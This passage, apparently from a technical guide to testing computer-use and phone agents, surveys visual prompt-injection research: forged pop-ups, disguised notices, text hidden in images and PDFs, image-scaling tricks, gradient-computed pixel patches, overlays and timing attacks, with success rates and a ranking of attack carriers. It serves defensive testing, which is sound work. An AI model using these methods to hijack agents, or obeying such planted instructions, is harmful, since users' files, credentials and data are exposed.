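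The user's task had a much clearer effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted request in 29 of 30 runs (96.67 per cent) when the user asked for replies to emails, and in 5 of 30 (16.67 per cent) when the user asked for a summary. Each task had ten cases, run three times each. The 56.7 per cent for email in the table above is the average of the two tasks.

Cao and colleagues conclude that an agent is more likely to adopt a request that resembles its task. Replying to emails already involves sending messages, so sending one more seems natural, while summarizing them involves no sending. A user who asks an agent to answer her emails has also arguably told it to deal with what the senders want, within limits she hasn't stated. In some of the attempts, the agent may therefore have read its instructions too broadly rather than mistaken a stranger for its user. Sending off bank details is harmful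 in either case. A tester could tell the two explanations apart by adding a line to the user's request that limits what the replies may contain.

In VPI-Bench, adding a warning to the agents' system prompts had no overall benefit. The warning told agents to expect prompt injections and to follow on-screen instructions only if they matched the user's intent. It lowered attack rates for some agents on some platforms and raised them for others.

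More specific warnings worked somewhat better in the other two studies. Telling the screenshot agent to ignore pop-ups left its click rate at 95.9 per cent, but a warning that also mentioned instructions to click lowered it to 52.0 per cent. In AdInject, general warnings about distractions and adverts barely changed the rate. A warning that named the advert's button lowered the rate from 93.5 to 56.9 per cent when placed next to the user's request, but only to 89.4 per cent when placed in the system prompt. These warnings worked best when the person writing them knew what the attack would look like, which a developer usually doesn't.

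### Results on newer models

In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on a set of cases that included 200 web cases with forged pop-ups and altered forms. They inserted each attack into a recorded run at a point where it fitted the task. As in the 2024 study, the attacker could see the user's task and change what the agent observed. GPT-5 chose the attacker's target in 44.0 per cent of the web cases, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 30.5 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro in 27.5 per cent. All three models now have successors.

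The score counts predicted clicks that fall inside the planted element. The test does not carry out the clicks, so the figures don't show whether the attack would have been completed. A model that accepts the false instruction but misses the element also counts as safe. This may partly explain why the lowest rate, 22.0 per cent, was for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, one of the smallest models in the test.

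The original prompts may also have encouraged compliance, because some included instructions for agents to handle dialog boxes on their own. Under a neutral prompt that treated screen content as evidence, the rates fell to 40.0 per cent for GPT-5, 21.0 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 24.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

GPT-5's 44.0 per cent is far below its 100 per cent attempt rate on VPI-Bench's pop-ups. The two tests differ in wording, agent software and what counts as a hit, and VPI-Bench lets the agent act over many steps. Both tests used the same model, so the lower figure is not evidence of progress.

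### Ordinary notices with a hidden destination

VPI-Bench's pop-ups state the attacker's aim openly. One, for instance, asks the agent to find a file with bank details and use it to fill in a form. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues point out that a real attacker doesn't need to do this. A pop-up can show an ordinary notice and put the harmful part in its button's link address, which doesn't appear on the screen.

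Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, uses six such notices. Two ask the visitor to prove that they are human, two ask for a sign-in, and two offer notifications or a browser extension. Depending on the page, the button downloads a file, opens a fake sign-in form or opens a page that asks for permissions. Any notice can be paired with any of these outcomes, so the visible text does not reveal the harm.

Disguised requests can get past defences that look for suspicious wording. One detector stopped every explicit VPI-Bench attack on a browser agent but let 87.0 per cent of the disguised ones succeed. A test that uses only explicit requests can therefore make a defence look complete even if it recognises only openly stated aims.

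Without a defence, the disguised attacks also succeeded more often, but much of the gap comes from how many steps the attacker asked for, so it isn't evidence that the disguise was more persuasive. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues tested VPI-Bench's explicit pop-ups on a browser agent using the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent attempted 98.8 per cent of the attacks and completed 35.1 per cent. It succeeded in 59 of 63 runs when the attacker only wanted a file uploaded, in none of 54 when it also had to delete the file afterwards, and in one of 54 when it had to edit the file. The same agent completed 89.3 per cent of the disguised attacks, which need only one click, sometimes followed by typing or a second click.

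Disguised notices also make it harder to say what the agent did wrong. People often click on notices like "your session has expired", and they are usually right to do so. A careful person could check the address of the page that opens, but the agents in this test did not receive the address behind the button, and those given only a screenshot had no page text either. A high attack success rate may therefore reflect missing information as much as poor judgement.

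A tester can check whether an agent lacked evidence or ignored it by building a second version of each page, with the same notice but a button that leads to the site's real sign-in page. Both versions are then run with and without the link address in the agent's input. Without the address, the agent has no way to tell the versions apart. If it still treats them alike when it has the address, it is ignoring evidence it received.

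## Testing with text in images and altered pixels

Words inside a picture, like those in the kettle page's banner, reach agents that receive screenshots. They can also reach agents whose software describes each picture in words for the model. An attacker who controls one picture on the page can use it in three ways:

- write readable words in it
- prepare it so that words emerge only when the agent's software shrinks it
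- change its pixels by amounts that a program has computed to make a model output the attacker's action, with no words at all

*SnapGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks in screenshots, also separates instructions written into the page from changes to individual pixels. The distinction matters because anyone can write words in a picture, but computing pixel changes requires the weights of the target model or a similar one.

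### Readable words in a picture

A model that can read a scanned letter can also read an instruction in a photo, but it may ignore the words as part of the picture. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) measured how often models obey such instructions. They tested closed models, which outsiders can use only through an API, without access to the weights. In each of 100 cases, a user asks a question about an image of a document, and the model has a tool that it should call only if the user's request requires it. The attacker can change only the image, and succeeds if the model calls the attacker's chosen tool with exactly the right arguments.

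Plain instructions in the style of VPI-Bench rarely worked. The researchers' own line of text supplies the beginning of the reply the attacker wants, instead of arguing for a new task. The model can still answer the user's question afterwards. Another language model then rewrites the line in response to the target's replies, for up to 50 rounds, with 32 versions in each. The table gives the percentage of successful cases.

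| Model | Plain instruction | New wording, one try | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 4 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 6 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 32 | 85 |

The last column overstates what an attacker could do with a single attempt, because a case counts as a success if any of up to 1,600 versions works. The attacker also tunes the line on the user's actual document and question. When the researchers put a tuned line on a different document with a different question, it worked in 30 per cent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

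Chen and colleagues also varied the look of the tuned line, again scoring the percentage of successful cases.

| Appearance of the line | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the top, high contrast | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| In the centre | 18 | 0 | 63 |
| Type 8 pixels high | 7 | 5 | 76 |
| Almost the colour of the page | 0 | 0 | 77 |

A test using only faint text would have produced no successes against Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, although the same line in clear type succeeded in nearly half the cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro did follow text that a person could easily overlook.

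These cases use documents rather than web pages, and the image arrives in the user's message. A browser agent often receives screenshots as tool results, which developers train models to trust less, and the researchers expect their attack to work less well there.

A picture can also strengthen a text attack. The researchers simulated OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and connect to chat services, including its built-in warnings against injections. The attacker tried to overwrite a file that the agent loads every time it starts. Adding a picture to the chat messages raised the success rate from 0 to 90 per cent with GPT-5.5 and from 32 to 100 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A tester who tries text and images only separately would miss this effect.

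### Words that appear when software shrinks the picture

Suppose the agent's software shrinks a picture of 6 × 6 pixels to 2 × 2 before sending it to the model, so that each pixel of the small picture stands for a block of nine. The numbers give brightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white):

```
10 10 10 | 10 10 10
10 10 10 | 10 90 10
10 10 10 | 10 10 10
---------+---------
10 10 10 | 10 10 10
10 90 10 | 10 10 10
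10 10 10 | 10 10 10
```

The simplest method, nearest neighbour, keeps one pixel from each block and drops the rest. If it keeps the middle one, the small picture is:

```
10 90
90 10
```

At full size, the picture is dark with two light specks, but at the small size, half of it is bright. With enough such specks, an attacker can draw letters that a person doesn't notice at full size but the model reads easily.

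The result depends on the method. If the software averages all nine pixels, the bright blocks come out at (8 × 10 + 90) / 9, or about 19, and the letters stay faint. Bilinear and bicubic interpolation, which many programs use, give some neighbouring pixels more weight than others. If the middle pixel counts for half and the other eight share the rest, the bright blocks come out at 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50. An attacker's picture made for one method may therefore show nothing under another.

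*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), from the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrated the attack on Google products. In the main example, a user gives a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for Gemini. When the software shrinks the image, an instruction appears, and the model sends data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The user sees no preview of the smaller image. The theft also depended on a connector to other services that by default approved every tool call without asking.

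The company reports success with Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Genspark, among others. In Vertex AI Studio, Google's workbench for developers, the screen showed the full-size image while the model received the small one. Software libraries implement the same scaling method differently, so the researchers first fed each product test images, such as checkerboards, and used the distortions to work out how it shrank images.

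This is good evidence that the weakness exists in real products, but Trail of Bits gives no success rates and describes no attack through a screenshot of a web page. That attack would probably be harder because the browser may resize the picture to fit the page before the agent's software shrinks the whole screenshot, and scrolling changes how the blocks line up with the picture. A 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, also titled *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, extends the idea to audio conversion and to dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

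A tester can isolate this effect by giving the model each picture both at full size and after the agent's own shrinking step. If the model follows the instruction only in the shrunken version, the resizing is responsible.

### Pixel changes computed against a model

A program can start from an ordinary picture and search for small changes that make the model produce the attacker's action. Let *s* be the screenshot, *u* the user's request, *y* the attacker's action and *δ* the change to each pixel. The mask *m* is 1 inside the region that the attacker controls and 0 everywhere else. The search tries to find

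*min over δ of − Σ log p(y | u, s + m·δ), with every entry of δ between −ε and ε*

where the sum runs over many screenshots and requests, so that the picture doesn't depend on one of them. Johnson and colleagues minimised much the same quantity to find their text triggers. Pixels make the search easier, because a program can change a brightness value by a tiny amount but has to swap whole pieces of text. At each step, the program uses the model's gradients to work out whether each pixel should be brighter or darker. It moves the pixel slightly, then pulls back any value outside the permitted range. If ε is 16 steps out of 256, a pixel that starts at 120 has to stay between 104 and 136.

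*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduces VisualWebArena-Adv, a set of 200 attack tasks on copies of an online shop, a forum and a classified ads site. The attacker is an ordinary seller or poster who can alter one of their own pictures within that limit of 16 steps. The picture takes up less than 5 per cent of the page's pixels. In some tasks the attacker's goal is to make the agent believe something false about a product, such as its colour, and in others it is to make the agent put the attacker's product in the basket or leave a comment.

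The attacks succeeded in up to 67 per cent of tasks, even though the agents ran on closed models such as GPT-4o. This is possible because some agents also contain a smaller, open model. In one design, this is a captioner, which describes each image in words for the main model. The attacker can adjust the picture until the captioner describes it falsely, and the closed model then reads that description. The researchers chose tasks that the best available agent could complete without an attack, and started each run on the page with the picture, so *reach* is 1.

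Computer-use agents add more steps between the picture and the model. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) hid "malicious image patches" in a desktop wallpaper and a social media post. Their agents first run a screen parser, which draws numbered boxes around buttons and text, and then shrink the screenshot. A patch that changed the boxes would alter the rest of the model's input and could spoil the attack, so the researchers kept the patches clear of the boxes and required the parser's output to stay the same. They also replaced the shrinking step with an approximation that gradients can pass through. Making the patches requires the model's weights, but they report that the patches still work with user requests and screen layouts that they didn't use to make them.

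*WebInject* (2025) studies an attacker who changes pixels across a whole web page, which only the page's owner or someone who has broken into the site can do. The agent's screenshot doesn't match those pixels exactly, because it also depends on the user's monitor. The researchers therefore trained a neural network for each target monitor, on 16,240 examples, to predict the screenshot from the page.

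*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker control only a square of about 300 × 300 pixels, such as an advert slot or a merchant's product card. An image generator redraws the picture so that it still looks natural, and the attack makes further pixel changes only in the darkest 30 per cent of it. The researchers tested this on 163 tasks using screenshots of real websites. An attack succeeded if the model chose the action and button the attacker wanted. No browser carried out the clicks.

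With the SeeAct framework and four open models, the attack succeeded in 70.2 to 97.2 per cent of tasks. With OpenClaw and one of those models, it succeeded in 98.5 per cent. Readable instructions in the same square succeeded in at most 27.0 per cent of tasks on SeeAct. The researchers' own version of the WebInject attack, which covered the full page but left out the training for several monitors, succeeded in 17.2 to 75.4 per cent. The attacker again had full access to the model, and each picture took about an hour to compute.

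### Moved pictures, compression and other screens

An image computed to manipulate a model can stop working when it is moved slightly. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues trained an image patch for one fixed spot on a page. The model produced the attacker's text in 11 of 12 trials with the patch at that spot, but in none of 96 trials across eight surrounding spots.

Real pages often move pictures, for example when a shop re-orders its listings, and the agent's numbered list changes with them. If the attacker's kettle moves from item 3 to item 5, a picture that makes the model answer "click 3" will promote a competitor. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, designed their attack, WebMirage, for this problem. During the search, they placed the attacker's picture in different slots among different neighbours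 and rebuilt the list each time.

The researchers also traced which part of the model's reply the agent's software uses to produce a click, and aimed the search at that part alone. This raised the average success rate from 70.4 to 91.9 per cent.

That average covers 2,250 tasks on 13 public websites and a copy of an online shop, with four agent set-ups and six open models. The researchers swapped the picture inside their own browser, so no other visitor saw the replacement. They counted a success only when the browser clicked the attacker's item, and included only tasks in which the agent had chosen a different item without the attack. The success rate fell by 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points on page arrangements the search had not covered. It was still 80.0 per cent in a stricter test with new neighbouring items and the picture moved three times.

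When Han and colleagues scored the VisualWebArena-Adv attack in the same way, it succeeded in only 8.9 to 15.6 per cent of tasks, and in at most 5.5 per cent on new page arrangements. The researchers had to adapt the attack to agents without a captioner, which may explain some of the drop, but it did no better on the set-ups that had one. The comparison suggests that sensitivity to position comes largely from how the attacker trains the image, and that an attacker who expects the page to change can prepare for it.

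Saving every product picture as a JPEG, at a quality of 75 out of 100, lowered WebMirage's success rate only from 91.9 to 75.2 per cent, and a slight blur lowered it to 82.5. Strong random noise cut it to 45.7 per cent, but the agents then chose correctly in only 58.5 per cent of clean tasks. MIRAGE used a single screen resolution and found that its results drop at others. It proposes training across many screen sizes, as WebInject did for monitors.

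### From the model's reply to the user's files

*AgentHijack* tests attacks with a harder goal than a click on the wrong kettle, which takes one action. The attacker tries to make the agent run a terminal command that copies a private key, changes a settings file or stops a service. The test combines 15 such goals with two web pages, four ordinary tasks and five agents, for a total of 600 runs. *AgentHijack* reports how often the model writes the attacker's text, how often the agent's software accepts that text as an action, and how often the computer ends up in the state the attacker wanted.

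| Model in the agent | Text | Accepted action | Changed computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 runs | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS would rank as the most vulnerable agent if the test stopped at the text stage, but none of its runs damaged the computer. It often clicked in the wrong place or repeated actions. Aguvis produced malformed commands, and EvoCUA kept inspecting the page instead of acting. As in WASP, the attacks' low final success rates are probably due more to the agents' incompetence than to resistance.

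The paper describes the text check as offline, so part of the fall from 84.5 to 47.0 per cent comes from the move to a live page, where drawing, cropping and compression alter the patch. The test also helps the attacker, because the researchers computed each patch on the model it attacks and all four ordinary tasks already require the agent to open a terminal. An attack on an agent that only reads pages would have to move it further from its task.

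### Closed models

The malicious image patches, WebInject, MIRAGE, WebMirage and AgentHijack attacks all use the target model's weights. An attacker without those weights can compute the image on an open model and try it on the closed target. If it also works there, researchers say the attack transfers. Published transfer rates are low, except between closely related models.

| Attack | On the model used to compute it | On other open models | On closed models |
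|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 70.2–98.5% | 8.4–14.6% | 8.4% (GPT-5.4), 13.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| WebMirage | 91.9% on average | 81.2–93.5% for related models, 4.5–23.8% for others | Not tested |
| AgentHijack | 20.3% end to end | Not tested | Not tested |

In Dai and colleagues' tests, a simple written instruction in the same square succeeded on GPT-5.4 in 13.5 per cent of tasks, more often than their computed picture did. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, a different written instruction succeeded in 12.3 per cent of tasks, close to the picture's rate.

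Chen and colleagues also re-ran attacks that use open models to compute an image. Two of these, including the version of the VisualWebArena-Adv attack that uses stand-in models, caused no tool calls on any of the three closed models, even when allowed to change each pixel without limit. A third attack, which hides its changes, succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that a long, exact output is much harder to force than a wrong label from an image classifier, because small differences between models can spoil any part of the output.

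The zero in this test is compatible with the 67 per cent in VisualWebArena-Adv, where agents could include an open captioner for the attacker to fool and many goals needed only a false belief or a click. In the later test, the closed models received the image directly, and the attacker needed a complete tool call. Tuned text transferred to other models better than altered pixels did. Lines of text tuned only on Claude Opus 4.7 caused the attacker's tool call in 20 per cent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

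Readable text rewritten over many rounds is therefore the more demanding test for an agent that runs on a closed model. Images with computed pixel changes become relevant when the agent's software also includes an open model, such as a captioner or a screen parser, so testers need to know every model that receives the image.

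## Testing desktop and phone agents through notifications, files and system windows

An agent that operates a whole desktop or phone can receive an injection from any program that puts something on the screen. The injection may appear in a notification, a file name, hidden text in a PDF or a window that imitates the operating system. An attacker needs only the user's email address to plant some of these, while others require software already running on the device.

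### What changes outside the browser

On a desktop, a program the user has started can usually open a window on top of any other, and no rule like the same-origin policy separates the two in a screenshot. Even a wallpaper can contain an attack, as with the malicious image patches. The agent may also have access to the user's files and a shell, which runs typed commands, so an instruction in a chat message can lead the agent to delete a file, as in RedTeamCUA.

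Recent models resist simple attacks of this kind much better than attacks that adapt. In *SIR*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker that improves its injections from experience, and checked files, services and permissions after each run. Its attacks succeeded in 24 per cent of cases on Claude Opus 4.8 and 28 per cent on Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 4 and 0 per cent for fixed, hand-written injections.

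Android separates programs more strictly than a desktop does. Each app runs in a sandbox, which stops it from reading another app's data or pressing another app's buttons without permission. But an agent works across apps, so it can do things that the app containing the injection can't.

### Notifications

Anyone who can send the user an email, a chat message or a calendar invitation can usually make a notification appear. The sender chooses the first words of the message, though the operating system determines how many of them are displayed.

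A notification can reach an agent that never opens the message. *Evaluating the Robustness of Multimodal Agents Against Active Environmental Injection Attacks* (2025) calls this an active injection, as opposed to text the agent has to come across. OS-Harm, a desktop benchmark by Kuntz and colleagues, also delivers instructions through desktop notifications instead of the channel the task would naturally use, according to *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (2025). An agent that obeys such a notification is unlikely to have mistaken it for part of its task, whereas a request in an email that the user wants answered is more ambiguous.

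Timing limits the attack. If a banner stays on the screen for *b* seconds and the agent takes a screenshot every *T* seconds, a banner that arrives at a random moment appears in a screenshot with probability

*min(1, b / T)*

*MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves notifications out of its phone benchmark for two reasons. Previews are short, and an agent that looks at the screen every 8 seconds has a 63 per cent chance of seeing a banner that lasts 5 seconds. But phones also keep notifications in a panel, so an agent may still read one later if the user asks what is new.

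### File names and hidden text in PDFs

Suppose a user asks her agent to file an invoice she received as an attachment. The sender chose the file's name, so an agent that lists the folder receives the sender's text before it opens any file. The screen may cut off a long name that a shell command would return in full. The attacker only has to get the file into a folder the agent reads, for example through a shared drive.

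Benchmarks have begun to include injections that reach the agent through desktop programs. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) puts phishing-style injections into emails that the agent opens in Thunderbird, a desktop mail program.

PDFs give the sender more ways to hide text. A PDF page contains commands that set the position, font, colour and drawing mode of its text. Many text-extraction programs ignore these settings, so they return words that are outside the page, white, tiny, or in a mode that draws nothing. Scanning software uses that last mode legitimately, to put searchable text behind the picture of a page.

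*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) uses 29,322 PDFs built from 4,983 base documents to test programs that detect hidden injections. Of these PDFs, 9,774 contain injections, and the rest are clean or harmless matched copies. The researchers kept an injected file only if the injected text appeared in raw extraction but stayed hidden when a program rendered the page and tried to read it. Testers who make their own PDFs can use the same check.

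The researchers' best detector combined the PDF's structure with its text. In each of 973 pairs, it gave the injected file a higher score than its harmless counterpart. With a fixed cut-off, it classified 95.9 per cent of those files correctly. A classifier that used only the text made no mistakes on the held-out files but failed their checks for shortcuts, which suggests it had learned to recognise traces of how they generated the data. PromptGuard, an existing text classifier, missed many injections because it received only the extracted words.

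The study did not run agents, so it doesn't show how often they would obey the hidden text. An agent receives that text if it extracts the invoice's words with a shell command, but not if it opens the invoice in a viewer and takes a screenshot. Because an agent with a shell can do either, a tester has to log how it read each file.

### Forged system dialogs

In the desktop and phone parts of MMA-SafetyBench, Wang and colleagues used forged system alerts, such as a crash warning with a reset button. They scored the model's predicted clicks, as in the web cases. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded under the original prompts and under neutral ones.

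| Model | Desktop, original prompt | Desktop, neutral prompt | Phone, original prompt | Phone, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.1 | 67.0 | 48.1 | 41.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.6 | 37.3 | 36.0 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.7 | 65.1 | 32.5 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 14.4 | 35.9 | 30.4 | 29.7 |

The original desktop prompt told the agent to trust on-screen prompts and not to wait for a person. The neutral prompt is therefore the fairer test, and most desktop rates stayed high under it. Llama's rate rose under the neutral prompt, so its low score under the original prompt is poor evidence of resistance. The 209 desktop attacks reuse 42 user tasks, so the figures cover fewer distinct tasks than the number of attacks suggests.

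As in the web cases, some attempts to comply fail because the model clicks in the wrong place. In one desktop run, the model said it would click the forged "AUTHORIZE" button, then gave coordinates outside it. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, counting such near misses and abandoned tasks raises the desktop figure from 42.6 to 78.9 per cent. The higher figure includes runs in which the alert only disrupted the user's task, so it doesn't measure how often the model tried to comply.

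A prompt that told the models to put refusing malicious requests above all later instructions lowered the average across all models and domains from 55.2 to 19.5 per cent. GPT-5 still clicked the attacker's button in 29.2 per cent of the desktop cases.

Real attackers have more limited options than the attacker in this test. A web page can draw a fake system dialog inside its own window, and an agent working from screenshots has to recognize it as fake from the window's frame. Jin and colleagues point out that an Android app can show a fake dialog on its own screen without extra permission. But the user must first install that app.

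### Overlays drawn by another app

An overlay is a window that one app draws over others, such as a floating chat bubble. Android apps need a permission to draw overlays, and they don't have it by default.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, studied what an installed malicious app could do to an agent that controls the phone from a PC. One attack covers the screen with text at 2 to 5 per cent opacity, too faint for a person to notice but readable in the screenshot. Another puts text where the phone's rounded corners hide it from the user but the screenshot still captures it. Some agents save each screenshot in shared storage before sending it to the PC, and an app with access to that storage can tamper with the file.

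All five agent frameworks in the study were vulnerable to at least six of its seven attacks. The researchers focused on getting content into the agent's input and did not tune the wording to be more persuasive. The results are therefore more informative about *d*, the share of runs in which the text reaches the agent, than about how often the agent obeys it.

### Nine carriers in one Android test

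In *Not an A11y* (August 2026), Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues compared nine carriers for prompt injections on Samsung phones. They used two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, with the open models Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. Both frameworks rely mainly on the accessibility tree, but MobileRun can also run without screenshots, which allows a direct comparison of agents with and without them.

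With eight carriers, the attacker tried to make the agent open the phone's settings, find the build number (which identifies the installed software) and include it in its reply. The ninth was an altered app guide, read by MobileRun's planner, with instructions to take other unauthorised actions. Each combination of carrier, model and set-up had five runs. The table adds together the results for the two models.

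| Carrier | MobileRun, tree only | MobileRun, tree and screenshot | Mobile-Use, tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 4 of 10 |
| Overlay in the app in use | 12 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 3 of 10 |
| Overlay from another app | 6 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 10 |
| Text present only in the accessibility tree | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Web page | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
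| Calendar entry | 13 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 3 of 10 |
| Note | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Contact entry | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 3 of 10 |
| App guide read by the planner | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Not available |

The first four carriers used essentially the same planted text, so their rows are the most comparable, although the user's task differed. Text hidden from the screen worked in 32 of 40 MobileRun runs, against 21 for notifications and 11 for overlays from another app. Hidden text worked equally well whether or not the agent had screenshots. Comparing the two channels would have exposed it, but the agents evidently didn't use the screenshot for this. With notifications, successes fell from 15 to 6 when the agent also had screenshots. The drop is probably more than chance, but the study doesn't establish its cause.

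The attacks' success rate depended heavily on the model. On MobileRun, it averaged 82.2 per cent with Gemma and 54.4 per cent with Qwen. On Mobile-Use, it averaged 75.0 per cent with Gemma and 15.0 per cent with Qwen. With Qwen on Mobile-Use, only the attacks through the web page and the hidden text succeeded.

The lower rows probably overstate how well the attacks work. The researchers wrote those injections to fit the task. For example, the note listed the build number as the last item on a grocery list, so an agent that looks it up may just be trying to finish the list. In the notification test, the user had asked the agent to check her notifications, so the result is weak evidence about notifications that arrive during other work. The agent also put the build number in its reply and did not send it to the attacker, so a success shows that the text redirected the agent but not that any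 data leaked.

Phone tasks often cross several apps, and two agents may take different routes through them, so an agent can seem safe only because it never met the injection. Jin and colleagues avoid this by running the task once, then choosing an injection point on the route the agent took. This makes agents easier to compare, but a real attacker doesn't know the route. Scoring also varies between phone benchmarks. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), which plants injections in the content of 13 Android apps, counts partly executed attacks as successes.

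### When the screen changes after the screenshot

An agent clicks based on a screenshot that is already several seconds old. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured an average delay of 6.51 seconds between screenshot and click for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten desktop tasks, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the resulting failure for browser agents. Let *s_c* be the state of the page when the agent looks, *s_u* its state when the agent acts, and *Bind(a, s)* the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The failure occurs when

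*s_c ≠ s_u and Bind(a, s_c) ≠ Bind(a, s_u)*

An agent may plan to click "Add to basket" but hit a "Subscribe" button that has since appeared in the same position. This isn't a prompt injection, because the agent read the page correctly and followed no injected instructions.

Xu's attacks changed the screen one second after the screenshot. The table shows how often the agent's click landed on the attacker's element or, in the last row, sent a form to the attacker.

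| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-screen window | 66.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Small window over the planned button | 100.0% | 57.8% | 0.0% |
| Transparent layer in the web page | 100.0% | 91.1% | 100.0% |

Two other changes, a fake notification in the corner and a central warning dialog, redirected none of Claude's clicks. The notification was too far from where Claude was about to click, and the dialog mostly made it stop. Neither result shows whether Claude would have obeyed the message in its next screenshot. The small window redirected none of Qwen's clicks because Xu had placed it where Claude tended to click, and Qwen clicked slightly below it, so that result doesn't show resistance either.

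All of these attacks require the attacker to already be running code in the user's desktop session, for instance through a malicious program. Such an attacker could often delete the files or send the data directly. The study provides good evidence that the gap is long enough to exploit, but little evidence of what a stranger could do by email.

A malicious phone app can do much more through an agent than alone, because the sandbox limits the app's own access. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested an app with no dangerous permissions. The user asks the agent to do something in that app. While the model is generating its next action, the app opens another app, and the planned tap lands on a button there. The researchers timed this gap in five of their six Android agents, and it averaged 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, depending on the agent. Redirecting a single tap worked on all six.

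Confirmation dialogs stopped most of the longer attacks unless the app had first given the agent a reason to accept them. When an unrelated screen came first, the agents accepted a file-deletion dialog in 1 of 60 trials. When the app had first claimed that the phone needed its cached files cleared, they accepted it in 34. Qian and colleagues describe a rise in acceptance from 0 to 100 per cent in their introduction, but only one of the six agents accepted every time.

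A remote attacker can also use the gap by changing a web page that the agent visits. Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built cases and five real websites. Every agent failed with at least one kind of change: a moved layout, a new value such as a higher price, or an expired code. Agents that selected an element by its identity often withstood layout changes, while those that clicked at coordinates did not. The Midscene framework received structured page data but still clicked by position, and failed in the same way as the screenshot agents. Testers therefore have to record how the agent acts as well as what input it receives.

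### Ranking the carriers by what a remote attacker needs

The order below starts with the carriers that ask least of a stranger who has no access to the device.

| Rank | Carrier | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text in an email, chat message, calendar invitation or shared file, including the file's name | A way to send it, and an agent that opens the message or lists the folder |
| 2 | Hidden text in a PDF | The same, and an agent that extracts the text |
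| 3 | Notification | A way to send a message, a preview long enough for the instruction, and a screenshot taken in time |
| 4 | Forged dialog or late change on a web page | A page that the agent visits |
| 5 | Fake dialog, hidden accessibility text or redirected tap in a phone app | An installed app, without special permissions |
| 6 | Overlay on top of other phone apps | An installed app and the overlay permission |
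| 7 | Window raised by a local program, or a changed guide in the agent's own files | Code on the machine or write access to the agent's files |

The attacks are ranked by the number of obstacles an attacker faces, not by success rate. Changing the app guide worked in all 20 runs, but an attacker who can edit the agent's files has already got past most of the protection. Attacks using ordinary text need no such access and still worked in most of the MobileRun runs.

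The order of ranks 2 and 3 depends on the agent. An agent that only takes screenshots will miss the hidden PDF text but may capture the notification. Jin and colleagues treat in-app dialogs as no more privileged than ordinary messages because neither requires a special Android permission. But a remote attacker would also have to persuade the user to install an app, which is a large extra step.

If there is time to test only one of these carriers, ordinary text in mail and shared documents is the best choice. Results for the last three ranks belong in a separate table for attackers who already have software on the device.

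## Judging whether a person would notice the attack

Some injections are invisible to the user, while a pop-up can cover half the screen. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Cao and colleagues concede that people would easily spot most of their injections, but they assume that the user hands over the task and doesn't supervise the agent. Dai and colleagues require stealth, and their threat model rules out conspicuous text and heavy pixel noise. Each assumption fits some situations, so a tester has to decide who might be watching and what they would see.

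### Four situations

| Situation | What the person sees | What the attacker has to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody watches the run | The agent's final reply and perhaps the result | Any sign of the harmful action in that reply |
| The user glances at the window | A few moments of the run | The injection and the agent's reaction, at those moments |
| The user approves each action | A description of the next action | The purpose of the action |
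| A moderator or advert reviewer checks the content first | The post, picture or advert | The instruction itself |

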